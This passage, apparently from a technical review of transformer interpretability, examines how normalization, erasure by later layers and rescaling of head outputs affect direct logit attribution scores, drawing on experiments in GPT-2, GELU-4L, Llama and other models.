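To check whether ignoring normalization had misled them, Hanna and colleagues replaced a component's direct contribution with the one it makes when the start year ends in 01, and recomputed the logits through the final normalization. For the most important neurons in the layer-10 MLP, the results had essentially the same pattern across start years and predicted years as when normalization was ignored, and differed only in magnitude. The researchers report that their results for attention heads were reproducible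 in the same way, but they don't show that comparison.

This is compatible with an error of 49%, because if every score were 1.5 times the direct effect, the error would be 50% and the pattern would still be perfect. The magnitudes were bound to differ here, since the projections weren't divided by any scale. A single neuron also usually changes the length of the stream very little, especially when another natural value replaces its activation. Accordingly, the separate direct effects of the top ten neurons added up to the effect of replacing all ten together. The comparison therefore supports using projections to see which answers a component favours, but it is weak evidence about how many logits an attention head contributes.

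### Attribution patching did not improve

Normalization was also a leading suspected cause of the errors in attribution patching. Nanda, who proposed the method, called normalization "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". The gradient through a normalization is zero along the vector being normalized, which matters most when the replacement is large.

Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts from the missing-name task, each paired with versions that reordered the names. At every position before every layer, they replaced the whole stream vector with its value on the other prompt and compared the result with the gradient's estimate. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors in the fine-tuned control and subtracted the same sum for the converted model, so a positive difference would mean that removing normalization had reduced the error.

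The mean over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. If the twelve layers were independent, which they aren't quite, the mean would be about one standard error from zero. Removing normalization made no detectable difference, which suggests that most of the error comes from other nonlinearities, such as the attention softmax and the MLP activation functions.

Zhang and Wang provide indirect support from models that still have their normalization. In Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching's error on the five most important components was 7% of the range of true effects on a greater-than task and 52% on a factual task. The normalization layers were the same in both cases, so their presence alone doesn't determine the size of the error.

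*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the gradient instead of the model, treating normalization scales, attention weights and part of each activation function as constants in the backward pass. On 100 pairs of missing-name prompts, this raised the correlation between estimated and measured effects of MLP outputs in GPT-2 large from 0.006 to 0.956, and the improvement was also large for whole stream vectors. Because the method freezes all three together, the results don't show how much each matters, but the null result in GPT-2 small suggests that dealing with normalization alone wouldn't have been enough.

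The null result covers only patches of whole residual stream vectors, which Baroni and colleagues chose because attribution patching was known to work badly on them. Replacing one head's output is a much smaller change. Normalization, the softmax and the MLPs are all closer to linear for smaller changes, so normalization could account for a larger or smaller share of the error when patching a single head. Their converted models are public, so someone could run the same test on individual heads.

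### Can the converted model stand in for the original?

Exact scores in a converted model describe the original only if the two work the same way, and they differ in at least one respect. The last MLP of the original GPT-2 contains a few *confidence neurons*, which rely on the final normalization. They write long vectors in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits after unembedding. These vectors increase the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization shrinks all the logits together. This makes the model less confident without changing its ranking of the tokens.

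A score along w does not measure how a component changes the margin through normalization. If the stream has length 10 and a confidence neuron adds a vector of length 5 perpendicular to both the stream and w, the stream's length rises to 11.2 and normalization reduces a margin of 3 to 2.68. The neuron's score is zero even though it lowers the margin by 0.32.

Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages. In the original model, the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the fine-tuned control and absent in the converted model, although the neurons still had their characteristic weights. These neurons' scores are exact in the converted model because the effect that the scores omitted no longer exists.

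The converted models also tend to be overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The change was much smaller in GPT-2 XL, where the converted model's entropy was 2.38, compared with 2.40 for the original and 2.36 for the control. The inactive neurons are only part of the reason. Disabling the top three of these neurons in the GPT-2 small control lowered its entropy to the converted model's level, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained.

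The converted model also handles the first token differently. In the original GPT-2 medium, a head in layer 3 increases the length of the first token's stream vector from about 500 to 3,600. In the converted model, the length stays between about 300 and 500, similar to other positions. Many heads attend mainly to the first token when no other token is relevant, a pattern called an attention sink. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3% after conversion. Some heads therefore distribute their attention differently, which can change what they write.

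The patching results on the missing-name task looked very similar in the original, the control and the converted model. But Baroni and colleagues don't compare individual heads' scores between the models, and they advise caution in using one model as a proxy for the other. Until someone makes that comparison, a ranking of heads from a converted model needs to be checked in the original model.

### Later conversions

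Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, found a way to remove all the normalizations together. They blend the two versions of each layer,

γ · (normalized vector) + (1 − γ) · (vector times a constant)

and gradually lower γ from 1 to 0 during training. The converted GPT-2 models had losses close to those of Baroni and colleagues, slightly lower for two sizes and slightly higher for the other two. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL's mean loss was 2.65 instead of 130.

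Models without a final normalization drift towards overconfidence because training favours ever longer final stream vectors, which give larger logits. Suppose the right token has probability p and leads every other token by at least m logits. Lengthening the vector by a small fraction δ then lowers the loss by at least about (1 − p)mδ. With p = 0.6, m = 1 and a vector 10% longer, the loss falls by at least about 0.04. A final normalization removes this effect because the vector's length no longer changes the logits. Kanavalau and colleagues replace the normalization with a penalty that ties the scale to a fixed target. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues recomputes the target for each batch, so the scale of all positions can still drift together.

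The most stable version keeps the final normalization and removes only the internal ones. Removing them made a 30-million-parameter model generate text up to 18% faster, but it wouldn't make attribution scores exact, because the final normalization is the one that makes a head's score differ from the head's direct effect.

These experiments convert GPT-2, a model family from 2019, or train small models of up to 30 million parameters. They don't show whether the method works on current models with many billions of parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) also works at the scale of GPT-2 small, using a variant with piecewise-linear functions in place of the softmax and MLP activation functions. Removing the variant's 25 normalizations raised its loss by only 0.0087.

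Somani used the resulting linearity to prove guarantees about the margin. If every entry of the final stream vector changes by at most ε, the margin falls by at most ε Σ_i |w_i|, so the answer can't change when the margin is larger than that. A small circuit for closing quotation marks passed this test on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. But Somani had also replaced the circuit's attention head with a hand-specified kind of program and retrained its outputs, so the guarantee covers the modified circuit, not the original model.

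Small models can also be trained without normalization from the start. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained such transformers on arithmetic to compare how much attention and MLPs contribute to the logits, and reports that adding RMSNorm preserved the qualitative patterns but made the differences between architectures smaller. Freezing the scale is still used for models that keep their normalization. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does this and describes the resulting sum as only approximately reconstructing the correct token's logit.

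## Later layers that erase what a head wrote

Later components respond to a head's output even in a model without normalization. For example, a later component can erase that output by writing its negative. Erasure happens in the unmodified run too, so a head can get a large score for a vector that is mostly gone from the residual stream by the time the model produces its answer.

### Write, use, erase

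A head writes a vector into the residual stream, and components in the next few layers use it. A later head or MLP then reads the vector and erases some or all of it by writing a negative copy.

Elhage and colleagues speculated that training might produce this erasure because space in the residual stream is limited. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 MLP neurons and 144 heads share a stream with only 768 dimensions. A vector that no later layer uses still takes up space, and erasing it, which they called memory management, would free that space for something else.

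Suppose the margin is 3 and an early head has a score of +1. A late MLP responds to the head's vector by writing −0.7 along the task direction, and everything else contributes 2.7. The scores add up exactly, since 1 − 0.7 + 2.7 = 3. But as with anti-erasure, the response disappears along with the head, so removing the head costs only 0.3. Removing the MLP's response alone raises the margin to 3.7. Both components could be near the top of a ranking by absolute score, although together they add only 0.3. (If the middle layers used the head's vector to produce part of the other 2.7, removing the head would cost that part as well.)

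### Six heads that cancel one

Janiak, Rager and colleagues found such a head in GELU-4L (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, 2023; revised for a workshop in 2024). GELU-4L is a small language model that Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. It has four layers with eight heads each, and its stream has 512 entries.

To find out how much of a head's output survives, they used the projection ratio

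PR(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|²

where b is the head's output and a is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the whole output is still there, and 0 means that none of it is left. If a is instead the output of another component, a ratio of −0.5 means that this component cancels half of what the head wrote.

They measured these ratios on 300 random samples of the training data. For head L0H2, the stream's ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there until the end of layer 1. The attention heads of layer 2 then reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer, L2H2 to L2H7, consistently wrote against L0H2's output and together cancelled a median of 90.7% of it. The middle half of the measurements ran from 70% to 113%, so the six heads sometimes cancelled more than L0H2 had written.

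The six heads might write the same vector whatever L0H2 does, so a negative ratio doesn't prove that they respond to it. To test this, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the stream that the six heads use to compute their values, and left it in place for every other component. This raised the ratio after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the cancellation depends on the heads reading what L0H2 wrote. In this run the ratio fell again after layer 2, which suggests that later components also erase some of the vector.

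Attention heads are not obvious candidates for erasing another head's output, because a head that copies information from an earlier position can cancel a vector at the current position only if the two positions hold similar vectors. This condition is probably easy to meet for L0H2, whose output seems to depend little on the text. An MLP doesn't have this difficulty because it reads and writes at the same position.

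### How much of the score goes

A ratio for the whole vector doesn't measure how much of the *score* is erased. For example, if a head writes (10, 1) and the task direction lies along the second entry, the head's score is 1. A later component that writes (−10, 0) cancels 99% of the head's vector by projection ratio but leaves the score unchanged.

Janiak and colleagues separately measured the scores for the model's two most likely next tokens at every position of 30 text samples. They isolated the part of the six heads' output that came from reading L0H2 and compared its score with L0H2's own. The correlation was −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613. So for each logit that L0H2 wrote towards one of the two tokens, the six heads wrote about 0.61 logits in the opposite direction, which is well below 90.7%. With the six heads' whole scores, the correlation was only −0.159,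 perhaps because these heads also do other work. Scanning a list of scores for pairs with opposite signs could therefore miss the erasure.

They also constructed prompts on which L0H2's score would mislead. They chose "bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore that begins many Python method names, because the unembedding vectors of these tokens line up with L0H2's output. Then they wrote a prompt for each token that made it the model's top prediction. For example, after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". L0H2 scores substantially in favour of "bottom", so an analyst might conclude that the head helps to work out where the object is.

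Replacing L0H2's input with the input it receives on 300 unrelated texts hardly changed its score. The same replacement drastically changed the score of the highest-scoring head on each prompt. So L0H2 favours "bottom" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard.

This last test concerns a different problem from erasure, because a head that writes the same vector on every input would get the same result even if no later layer erased anything. Comparing matched prompts would expose such a head. The test also recorded changes in scores, not in the model's logits. The researchers picked the tokens to fit the head, so the four prompts show that misleading scores exist but not that they are common. They advise using many prompts with different right answers, so that a constant push towards "bottom" averages out, and supplementing scores with patching experiments.

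### Copy suppression

The later heads in GELU-4L cancel a vector regardless of which tokens it promotes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head, L10H7 in GPT-2 small, that instead suppresses a particular prediction. This head is the negative name mover from the missing-name task.

Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", because the word has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In a sample of predictions on ordinary web text, drawn from the 5% where the head helped most, 80% fitted this pattern. The head's weights also fit it, since for 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

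They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept only the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' logits. This remainder reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

Copy suppression also helps compensate for missing heads. When the three name movers are removed, L10H7 and the other negative head, L11H10, account for 39% of the compensation because they have less of a prediction to suppress. Backup heads supply much of the rest.

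McDougall and colleagues didn't know why such heads form. One of their theories was that models first learn to copy too much and then learn to limit the copying, and they proposed testing it on saved copies of a model from different stages of training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) did this with Pythia models and found that, on missing-name prompts, suppression came after copying. Early in training, Pythia-160M chose the right name over the repeated one on only 32% of these prompts, well below chance. Heads that copied the repeated name were already active, while the head that later suppresses it gave that name less than 1% of its attention. In models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, transplanting the suppressing head's final weights into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement in the margin.

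The suppression also doesn't seem to depend on whether the copied word is correct. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that heads of this kind suppress true statements in the prompt as well as false ones.

### MLP erasure in the Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family normally erase some of what earlier layers wrote, lowering the logit of the most likely token. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed one attention layer, the late MLPs lowered the logit less. A later attention layer also sometimes took over the removed layer's contribution, which they named the Hydra effect.

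Two small formulas show how these responses differ. Let a component write x, which normally equals u, and let a later component add f:

y = x + f(x, u)

For erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. For self-repair, f is 0 when x = u, and u otherwise, so y is always u. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases. But in the unmodified run, the later component contributes −u under erasure and 0 under self-repair, so an analyst can tell the two apart without removing the head's contribution, at least when the erasure or repair is this exact.

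In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 lowered the logit by about 0.3. The share from each response changed with depth. When attention in layer 23 of 32 was removed, nearly all the compensation came from MLPs erasing less.

### Evidence from larger models

In the most direct recent test, Patrawala and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between what one layer writes and what the next writes, over about 100,000 tokens. In the five model families where adjacent layers oppose each other, the similarity averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart showed no such opposition. If both layers write vectors of equal length, −0.2 means the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first wrote, far less than in GELU-4L.

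The opposition depends on the earlier layer. Strengthening that layer's contribution to the next layer's input increased the opposition, and weakening the contribution reduced it. The next layer's response also varies by direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers approximated its response to small changes in its input as a linear map. Along many of the directions that mattered most in the earlier layer's output, the response was close to −1 times the change, where −1 would be complete erasure, but along others it was about +0.5, which reinforces the change. MLPs did most of the cancelling, while attention layers tended to reinforce one another.

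Only the layers above a head can erase what it wrote, so the depth at which erasure happens matters for attribution. Patrawala and colleagues found erasure mainly in the first two-thirds of each model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output in Llama 3.1 70B with the residual stream it was added to. The outputs opposed the stream in much of the first half of the model and mostly reinforced it in the second half. They used only ten mathematics problems, and a layer that erases one thing while writing another can look neutral on this measure.

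*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) seems to find the opposite. In 12 models, neurons in the last layers tended to write the negative of the direction they detect, while neurons in early and middle layers tended to strengthen it. But this result comes from the weights alone, which don't show how often or how strongly a neuron is active. A few very active neurons could outweigh many less active ones, so both results can be true.

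The clearest case of write, use and erase in large models involves *massive activations*, which are enormous values in a few entries of the stream at a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced them in seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (a block is one attention layer or one MLP) write these values, and one or more blocks near the end cancel them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. Between those blocks, the massive activations help create attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 writes them and block 62 cancels them.

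Models don't erase everything they have finished using, however. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) examines why massive activations survive so many layers that could subtract them, and finds that those layers' input weights are largely insensitive to them. In small transformers that sort lists, *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) subtracted the first attention layer's output from the final stream, after the first MLP had used it. The top prediction stayed the same at least 98.5% of the time in all 17 models tested. A leftover vector is harmless if it barely affects the answer, and its score along w will then usually be small.

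These studies measure layers, blocks and neurons. It is still unknown how often a later layer erases most of a single head's score in a large model.

### Is the score wrong?

Janiak and colleagues call the scores of a head like L0H2 misleading and suggest they may be largely artifacts of erasure. One can defend the scores using McGrath and colleagues' definition of the direct effect. In the example with the late MLP, deleting the head's vector from the final sum while keeping every other vector unchanged does lower the margin by 1.

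The defence is correct, but it describes an odd case. Keeping every other vector includes keeping the −0.7 that the MLP wrote in response to the head. The resulting stream contains the correction without the thing it corrected, which the model would never produce by itself. So the score correctly measures what the head wrote, but it is poor evidence that the head pushes the model towards an answer. McGrath and colleagues similarly conclude that one should also consider the MLPs in between.

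One can also keep the decomposition but count the MLP's response of −0.7 in the head's score instead of the MLP's. The head's score is then 0.3, and the total stays at 3. This requires knowing which part of the MLP's output is a response to the head, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

### Checking a head layer by layer

The first step in checking for erasure is to record the head's output o_h in the unmodified run and compute the projection ratio between the residual stream and o_h after every later attention layer and MLP. If the ratio drops sharply at some depth, the next step is to compute the score along w of each component there, because a component can cancel most of o_h without changing the score.

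The next step is to run the model again with o_h subtracted only from the suspected eraser's input. It helps to keep that input's normalization scale fixed, so that the subtraction doesn't rescale the rest of the input. The next table shows three possible results for a head that scores +1 and a later component that scores −0.7.

| Later component | Its score with the head hidden | Cost of removing the head |
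|---|---|---|
| Responds fully to the head | 0 | 0.3 |
| Responds partly | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Doesn't respond | −0.7 | 1.0 |

All three cases look the same in the unmodified run. The last one occurs in practice. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a head that suppresses what a second head copies, although the two work in parallel and neither receives the other's output.

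For an attention head, the experimenter has to change the input through which the head responds. The erasing heads in GELU-4L respond through their values, so hiding L0H2 from those values was enough. L10H7 responds by attending more strongly to a word that the model is already predicting, so the experimenter has to hide the earlier heads from its queries. Hiding only the part of their output along the predicted word's unembedding vector isn't enough, because McDougall and colleagues found that other directions also influence L10H7.

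The figures in the table rest on the assumptions that only one component responds and that the final scale stays fixed. If several components in different layers erase the same head's output, blocking that output from reaching one of them leaves more for the next to erase, as the second fall in GELU-4L's projection ratio suggests. Removing the head entirely and measuring the margin shows whether the check missed a component.

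## Rescaling heads: experiments that multiply a head's output

Removing a head multiplies its output by 0, which tests its attribution score, a_h, at only one gain. The score also predicts the effect of halving, doubling or reversing that output, because a gain of 1 + β changes the margin by βa_h when everything else is frozen. Researchers have tried gains from −1.7 to 10,000, mostly to control what a model writes rather than to test scores. When they chose heads by comparing outputs with a direction, rescaling those heads usually changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. Few of the experiments measured a margin, so it is much less clear whether the changes were the expected size.

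### Reversing and amplifying heads that write about a topic

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, looked for heads that specialize in a topic, such as country names or colours. They used matching pursuit, a procedure that approximates a signal by a weighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed dictionary. Here the signal is one head's output on many prompts, and the dictionary holds the unembedding vectors of words on the topic. Each round has three steps:

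1. Take the dot product of every dictionary vector with the head's output on each prompt, and pick the vector with the largest total absolute value.
2. Fit the outputs as weighted sums of all the vectors picked so far.
3. Subtract the fit and start the next round with what remains.

After about 50 rounds, the head's score is the fraction of the variance in its outputs that the fit explains. The first step on a single prompt is the same projection that direct logit attribution uses, but the final score differs from an attribution score in two ways. It is a fraction, so a head that writes tiny vectors can score as high as one that writes large ones. The first step also uses absolute values, so a head that lowers the logits of country names can score as high as one that raises them.

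Basile and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the top-scoring heads by −1. This corresponds to β = −2, so the frozen prediction is twice the effect of removal. In Mistral-7B, reversing 8 of the 1,024 heads noticeably worsened performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions declined more gradually, and reversing random heads in the same layers had no significant effect.

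They also ranked heads by a plain projection, the average logit that each head's output gives to country names. Reversing the outputs of those heads hurt both kinds of question equally. But a head that raises the logits of all plausible answers also gets a high average for countries. Using a margin instead, by subtracting the average logit of other answers, might have excluded such heads. Both rankings also used outputs averaged over the tokens of the question, whereas an attribution score uses the output at the position where the model produces its answer.

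In another experiment, the model LLaVA-NeXT-7B wrote captions for photographs. The table gives the number of words on each topic after rescaling 32 heads, relative to the unmodified model.

| Topic | Gain −1, matching pursuit | Gain −1, projection | Gain 5, matching pursuit | Gain 5, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.44 | 1.19 |
| Sentiments | 0.03 | 1.00 | 4.57 | 0.87 |
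| Quantities | 0.09 | 1.04 | 1.61 | 0.33 |

Multiplying the outputs of the heads selected by matching pursuit by −1 removed the word "pink" from a caption about a dachshund in a pink sweater, and multiplying them by 5 made the caption describe the dog as "black and brown". For quantities, amplifying the heads selected by plain projection reduced the number words in captions instead of increasing them. It also cut the captions' overall quality score to 54% of its original value, so general damage may partly explain the missing number words.

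If the word counts were linear in the gain, raising it from 1 to 5 would change them twice as much as lowering it from 1 to −1, in the opposite direction. The predicted and actual rises are 1.72 and 1.44 for colours, 1.94 and 3.57 for sentiments, and 1.82 and 0.61 for quantities. These mismatches don't show that the logits respond nonlinearly, because a count can't fall below zero and a word appears in a caption only if its logit is higher than every alternative's.

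Basile and colleagues also multiplied the outputs of the 32 colour heads by factors from 2 to 8. Colour words became steadily more common as the factor increased, and caption quality fell by up to 12% for factors up to 5.

### Heads chosen by cosine similarity

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, represent a concept by a single vector. They choose the 3 to 10 heads whose outputs have the highest average cosine similarity with that vector, and multiply the outputs of all these heads by the same number s. Cosine similarity has the same sign as the output's projection onto the vector, but it doesn't depend on the output's length.

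The experiment on the concept "French" used a vector from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal vectors into more interpretable directions. It rescaled five of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B-IT, all in later layers. Multiplying their outputs by s = −1 reduced the share of 3,188 French questions that the model answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. Adding or subtracting the autoencoder's vector directly reduced it to 3.98% at best. Reversing the sign of the heads' outputs for "San Francisco" had broader effects. When asked for five cities in California, the model listed New York and London.

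Su and colleagues used s = 10,000 to amplify these concepts, and this made the model repeat itself. No linear prediction can hold at such a gain, because a head with a score of 0.1 would have to raise the margin by about 1,000 logits, far more than the final normalization allows.

Much smaller gains were used for mathematical reasoning. Multiplying the outputs of five heads by 1.4 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 84.61% to 85.44%, and a gain of 1.2 in Gemma-7B raised it from 54.36% to 56.71%. The first improvement amounts to about 11 of the test's 1,319 questions. The gains came from a grid search, and picking the best of several gains tends to overstate the improvement unless it is measured on questions that were not used in the search.

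The reasoning vector is also poorly suited to predicting the effect of a gain. It is an average of residual stream vectors on worked problems, without an average over contrasting prompts subtracted. Heads that align with it therefore tend to write along the stream itself. If the vector comes from the final layer, as is usual in this method, the final normalization cancels most of the direct effect of amplifying those heads, even if their projections are large. Any improvement would then have to come mainly through later layers or other token positions.

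Subtracting a second average removes the common part, but can leave a difference that is small and hard to interpret. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports negative results for several ways of changing how small models behave, including scaling down selected heads. To choose heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B, it projected their outputs onto the difference between the averages for wrong and correct responses. The top heads appeared to separate the two groups by more than 1.3 standard deviations, but the cosines between the averages were 0.96 to 0.998. The paper concludes that the groups are not linearly separable, which doesn't follow from the cosines alone. For example, averages of (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but the second entry could still separate the groups perfectly. A better reason to doubt the separation is that measuring it on the same responses that defined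 the direction exaggerates it.

Su and colleagues' last experiment, on an image classifier, is closer to the setting of attribution scores because the concept vector for a label such as "tabby cat" is the label's own unembedding vector. They chose three heads per label and varied s from 1 down to −1. As s decreased, accuracy on the chosen label dropped quickly to 0%, while accuracy on the full set of images fell little on average. Alignment with the output direction therefore predicted which label would lose accuracy. They measured accuracy rather than logits, so the experiment doesn't show whether the label's logit fell linearly with s.

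### Scaling only part of a head's output

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, chose heads by their attribution scores. They wanted models to follow the system message, which the developer writes, when it conflicts with the user's message. For example, the system message might ask for answers in English while the user asks for French.

Their method, V-Steer, doesn't multiply a whole head output. A head's output is a weighted sum over token positions, so it splits into a part o_A read from the system's instruction, a part o_B read from the user's conflicting instruction, and a part o_R from everything else. V-Steer multiplies the stored value vectors at the two instructions, which changes the output to

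3.5 o_A + 0.25 o_B + o_R

The edit comes after the model has processed the prompt, so it changes what later tokens read from the prompt but not what the model computed at the prompt's positions.

Zeng and colleagues choose heads by projecting o_A and o_B onto the unembedding vector of the first token the model was about to write, which gives φ_A and φ_B. They steer a head when φ_B exceeds φ_A by more than a small threshold. In models where several heads share value vectors, selecting one head also steers the others in its group.

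With normalization and later layers frozen, steering changes the logit of that first token by 2.5φ_A − 0.75φ_B. If φ_A is 0.1 and φ_B is 0.8, the logit falls by 0.35, as intended. But if φ_A is 0.5 and φ_B is still 0.8, the method still selects the head, and the logit rises by 0.65. Steering could still help in that case if the system's instruction raises a rival token's logit by more, but a score for one token doesn't measure that.

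Zeng and colleagues compared five ways of choosing heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of responses that followed the system's instruction, averaged over four kinds of prompt, and the share that degenerated into repetition.

| Heads steered | Followed the system | Degenerate responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | not reported |
| Chosen by attribution | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| Chosen by gradient × activation | 82.4% | 0.02% |
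| All | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| All except those chosen by attribution | 9.8% | 0.38% |

Gradient × activation replaces the unembedding vector with the gradient of the token's log-probability, so it accounts for how later layers respond to a small change. It did no better than the direct projection. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the two methods find essentially the same important heads. The accuracies alone don't establish that, since a random half of the heads already gives 61.6%, which means quite different sets can work. The accuracies do show that the low-scoring heads were not enough by themselves. Both methods use the scores only to choose which heads to steer, so they can work even if the scores are the wrong size.

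The gains needed little tuning, but measuring behaviour alone could be misleading at extreme values. Strong steering could make the model seem more resistant to hijacking because its output had stopped making sense, rather than because it was following the system message. In a cruder version that boosted the entire system message and suppressed the entire user message, the default gains also lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 66.1% to 57.6%.

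Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, also scaled part of a head's output, but they measured log-odds. They asked models which of two equally experienced people should give a talk on feng shui, a Chinese person or someone of another background, with "either" as a third option. They measured

S = log( P(either) / (P(first person) + P(second person)) )

and took the strength of the cultural association to be how much S changes when the prompt includes a person from the related culture. A classifier trained on attention patterns picked out two or three heads per model that attend from the person to the cultural item. The researchers then multiplied what that attention contributes to each head's output by factors from 0 to 3.

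In four of the eight models, the association grew steadily stronger as the factor increased. Removing the contribution weakened the association by 12% to 23%, but doubling or tripling the contribution strengthened it by only 5% to 11%. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the association dropped substantially at a factor of 3. So in these models, amplification had diminishing or reversed effects on a quantity close to a margin.

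Attribution scores would not have predicted any of these results. The heads write the relevant information at the tokens that name the person, before the position where the model answers, so their scores are zero at every gain.

### Gains learned from data

One can also train the gains instead of choosing heads and gains by hand. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give every head its own gain 1 + β_h and train the β_h from zero on a few labelled examples, with the rest of the model frozen. The loss is the usual one for predicting the right answer, plus a penalty on the size of the β_h. After training, the gains fold into the output matrices, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

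The method learns only 512 numbers for Llama-3.2-1B. With ten training examples, it averaged 74.95% accuracy over six classification datasets and four models. The best of three standard fine-tuning methods, with hundreds of times as many trainable parameters, averaged 71.22%. With about 300 or more examples, the other methods did better. For Llama-3.2-1B on phishing detection with 100 examples, rescaling a single head improved accuracy by about 2 points, and rescaling five improved it by about 4.

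Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, also learned one number per head, called a gate, but restricted it to between 0 and 1, so training could weaken a head but not amplify it. A head whose gate stays at 1 might be important, or it might make no difference. To tell these cases apart, they fitted the gates once, then trained them further in two separate runs, one with a slight pressure to keep heads and one with a slight pressure to remove them.

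| Role | Gate under pressure to keep | Gate under pressure to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

Experiments tested these roles in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer, switching off interfering heads raised it, and switching off irrelevant heads hardly changed it.

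The roles were much less stable than those results suggest. Across ten repetitions with different random seeds, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering at least once. At most 1.5% of any model's heads were facilitating every time on the syntax task, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics.

Redundancy would explain this. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Training that pushes the model to use fewer heads keeps one and drops the other, and which one it keeps can depend on the seed. Both heads may have the same attribution score in the unmodified model, so you can't tell from the score that either can be removed only while the other remains. Nam and colleagues didn't compute attribution scores, but they found that heads with large patching effects tended to be facilitating in at least one repetition.

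### Two heads at three gains

In Llama-3.2-1B, two heads, L15H14 and L15H3, had large positive β values on all four datasets that Oikarinen and colleagues examined. To test whether these heads help with classification in general, the researchers manually set the gain of both and left the other heads unchanged.

| β for both heads | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (removed) | 66.81% | −3.87 |
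| 0 (unmodified) | 70.68% | 0 |
| 1 (doubled) | 71.67% | +0.99 |

Removing the heads lowers accuracy almost four times as much as doubling their output raises it, so a curve through the three points flattens as the gain rises. If accuracy were linear in the gain, the two changes would be equal and opposite.

The final normalization could produce such a curve. In the earlier worked example, removing a head subtracted 0.71 logits and doubling it added 0.20, a similar ratio. Both heads are also in the model's last layer, followed only by one MLP and the final normalization, so normalization accounts for more of the possible nonlinearity than it would for an earlier head.

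But accuracy can change asymmetrically even if every margin is linear in the multiplier. Suppose there are two labels and the two heads together add exactly 1 logit to the right label's margin on every prompt. Removing them makes the model wrong on prompts whose margin was between 0 and 1, and doubling them makes it right on prompts whose margin was between −1 and 0. If 4% of prompts are in the first range and 1% are in the second, removing the heads lowers accuracy by 4 points and doubling them raises it by 1, which is close to the observed pattern.

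Having more than two labels can also create curvature, even when each margin is linear in β. One of the four datasets has four labels and another has six. The model is right only if the correct label beats every other label, so the smallest margin determines whether it is right. Suppose the margin over one wrong label is 1 + β and the margin over another is 1 − β/2. Both are straight lines, but the smaller of the two rises from 0 at β = −1 to 1 at β = 0, then falls to 0.5 at β = 1.

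The gain from doubling is also small compared with the noise. The baseline of 70.68% is an average over ten random choices of prompt examples. Oikarinen and colleagues report uncertainties of 0.8 to 3.6 points for the four datasets, which gives about 1.3 points for the average if the errors are independent. The uncertainty in the differences would be smaller if all three conditions used the same examples, but the paper doesn't report it.

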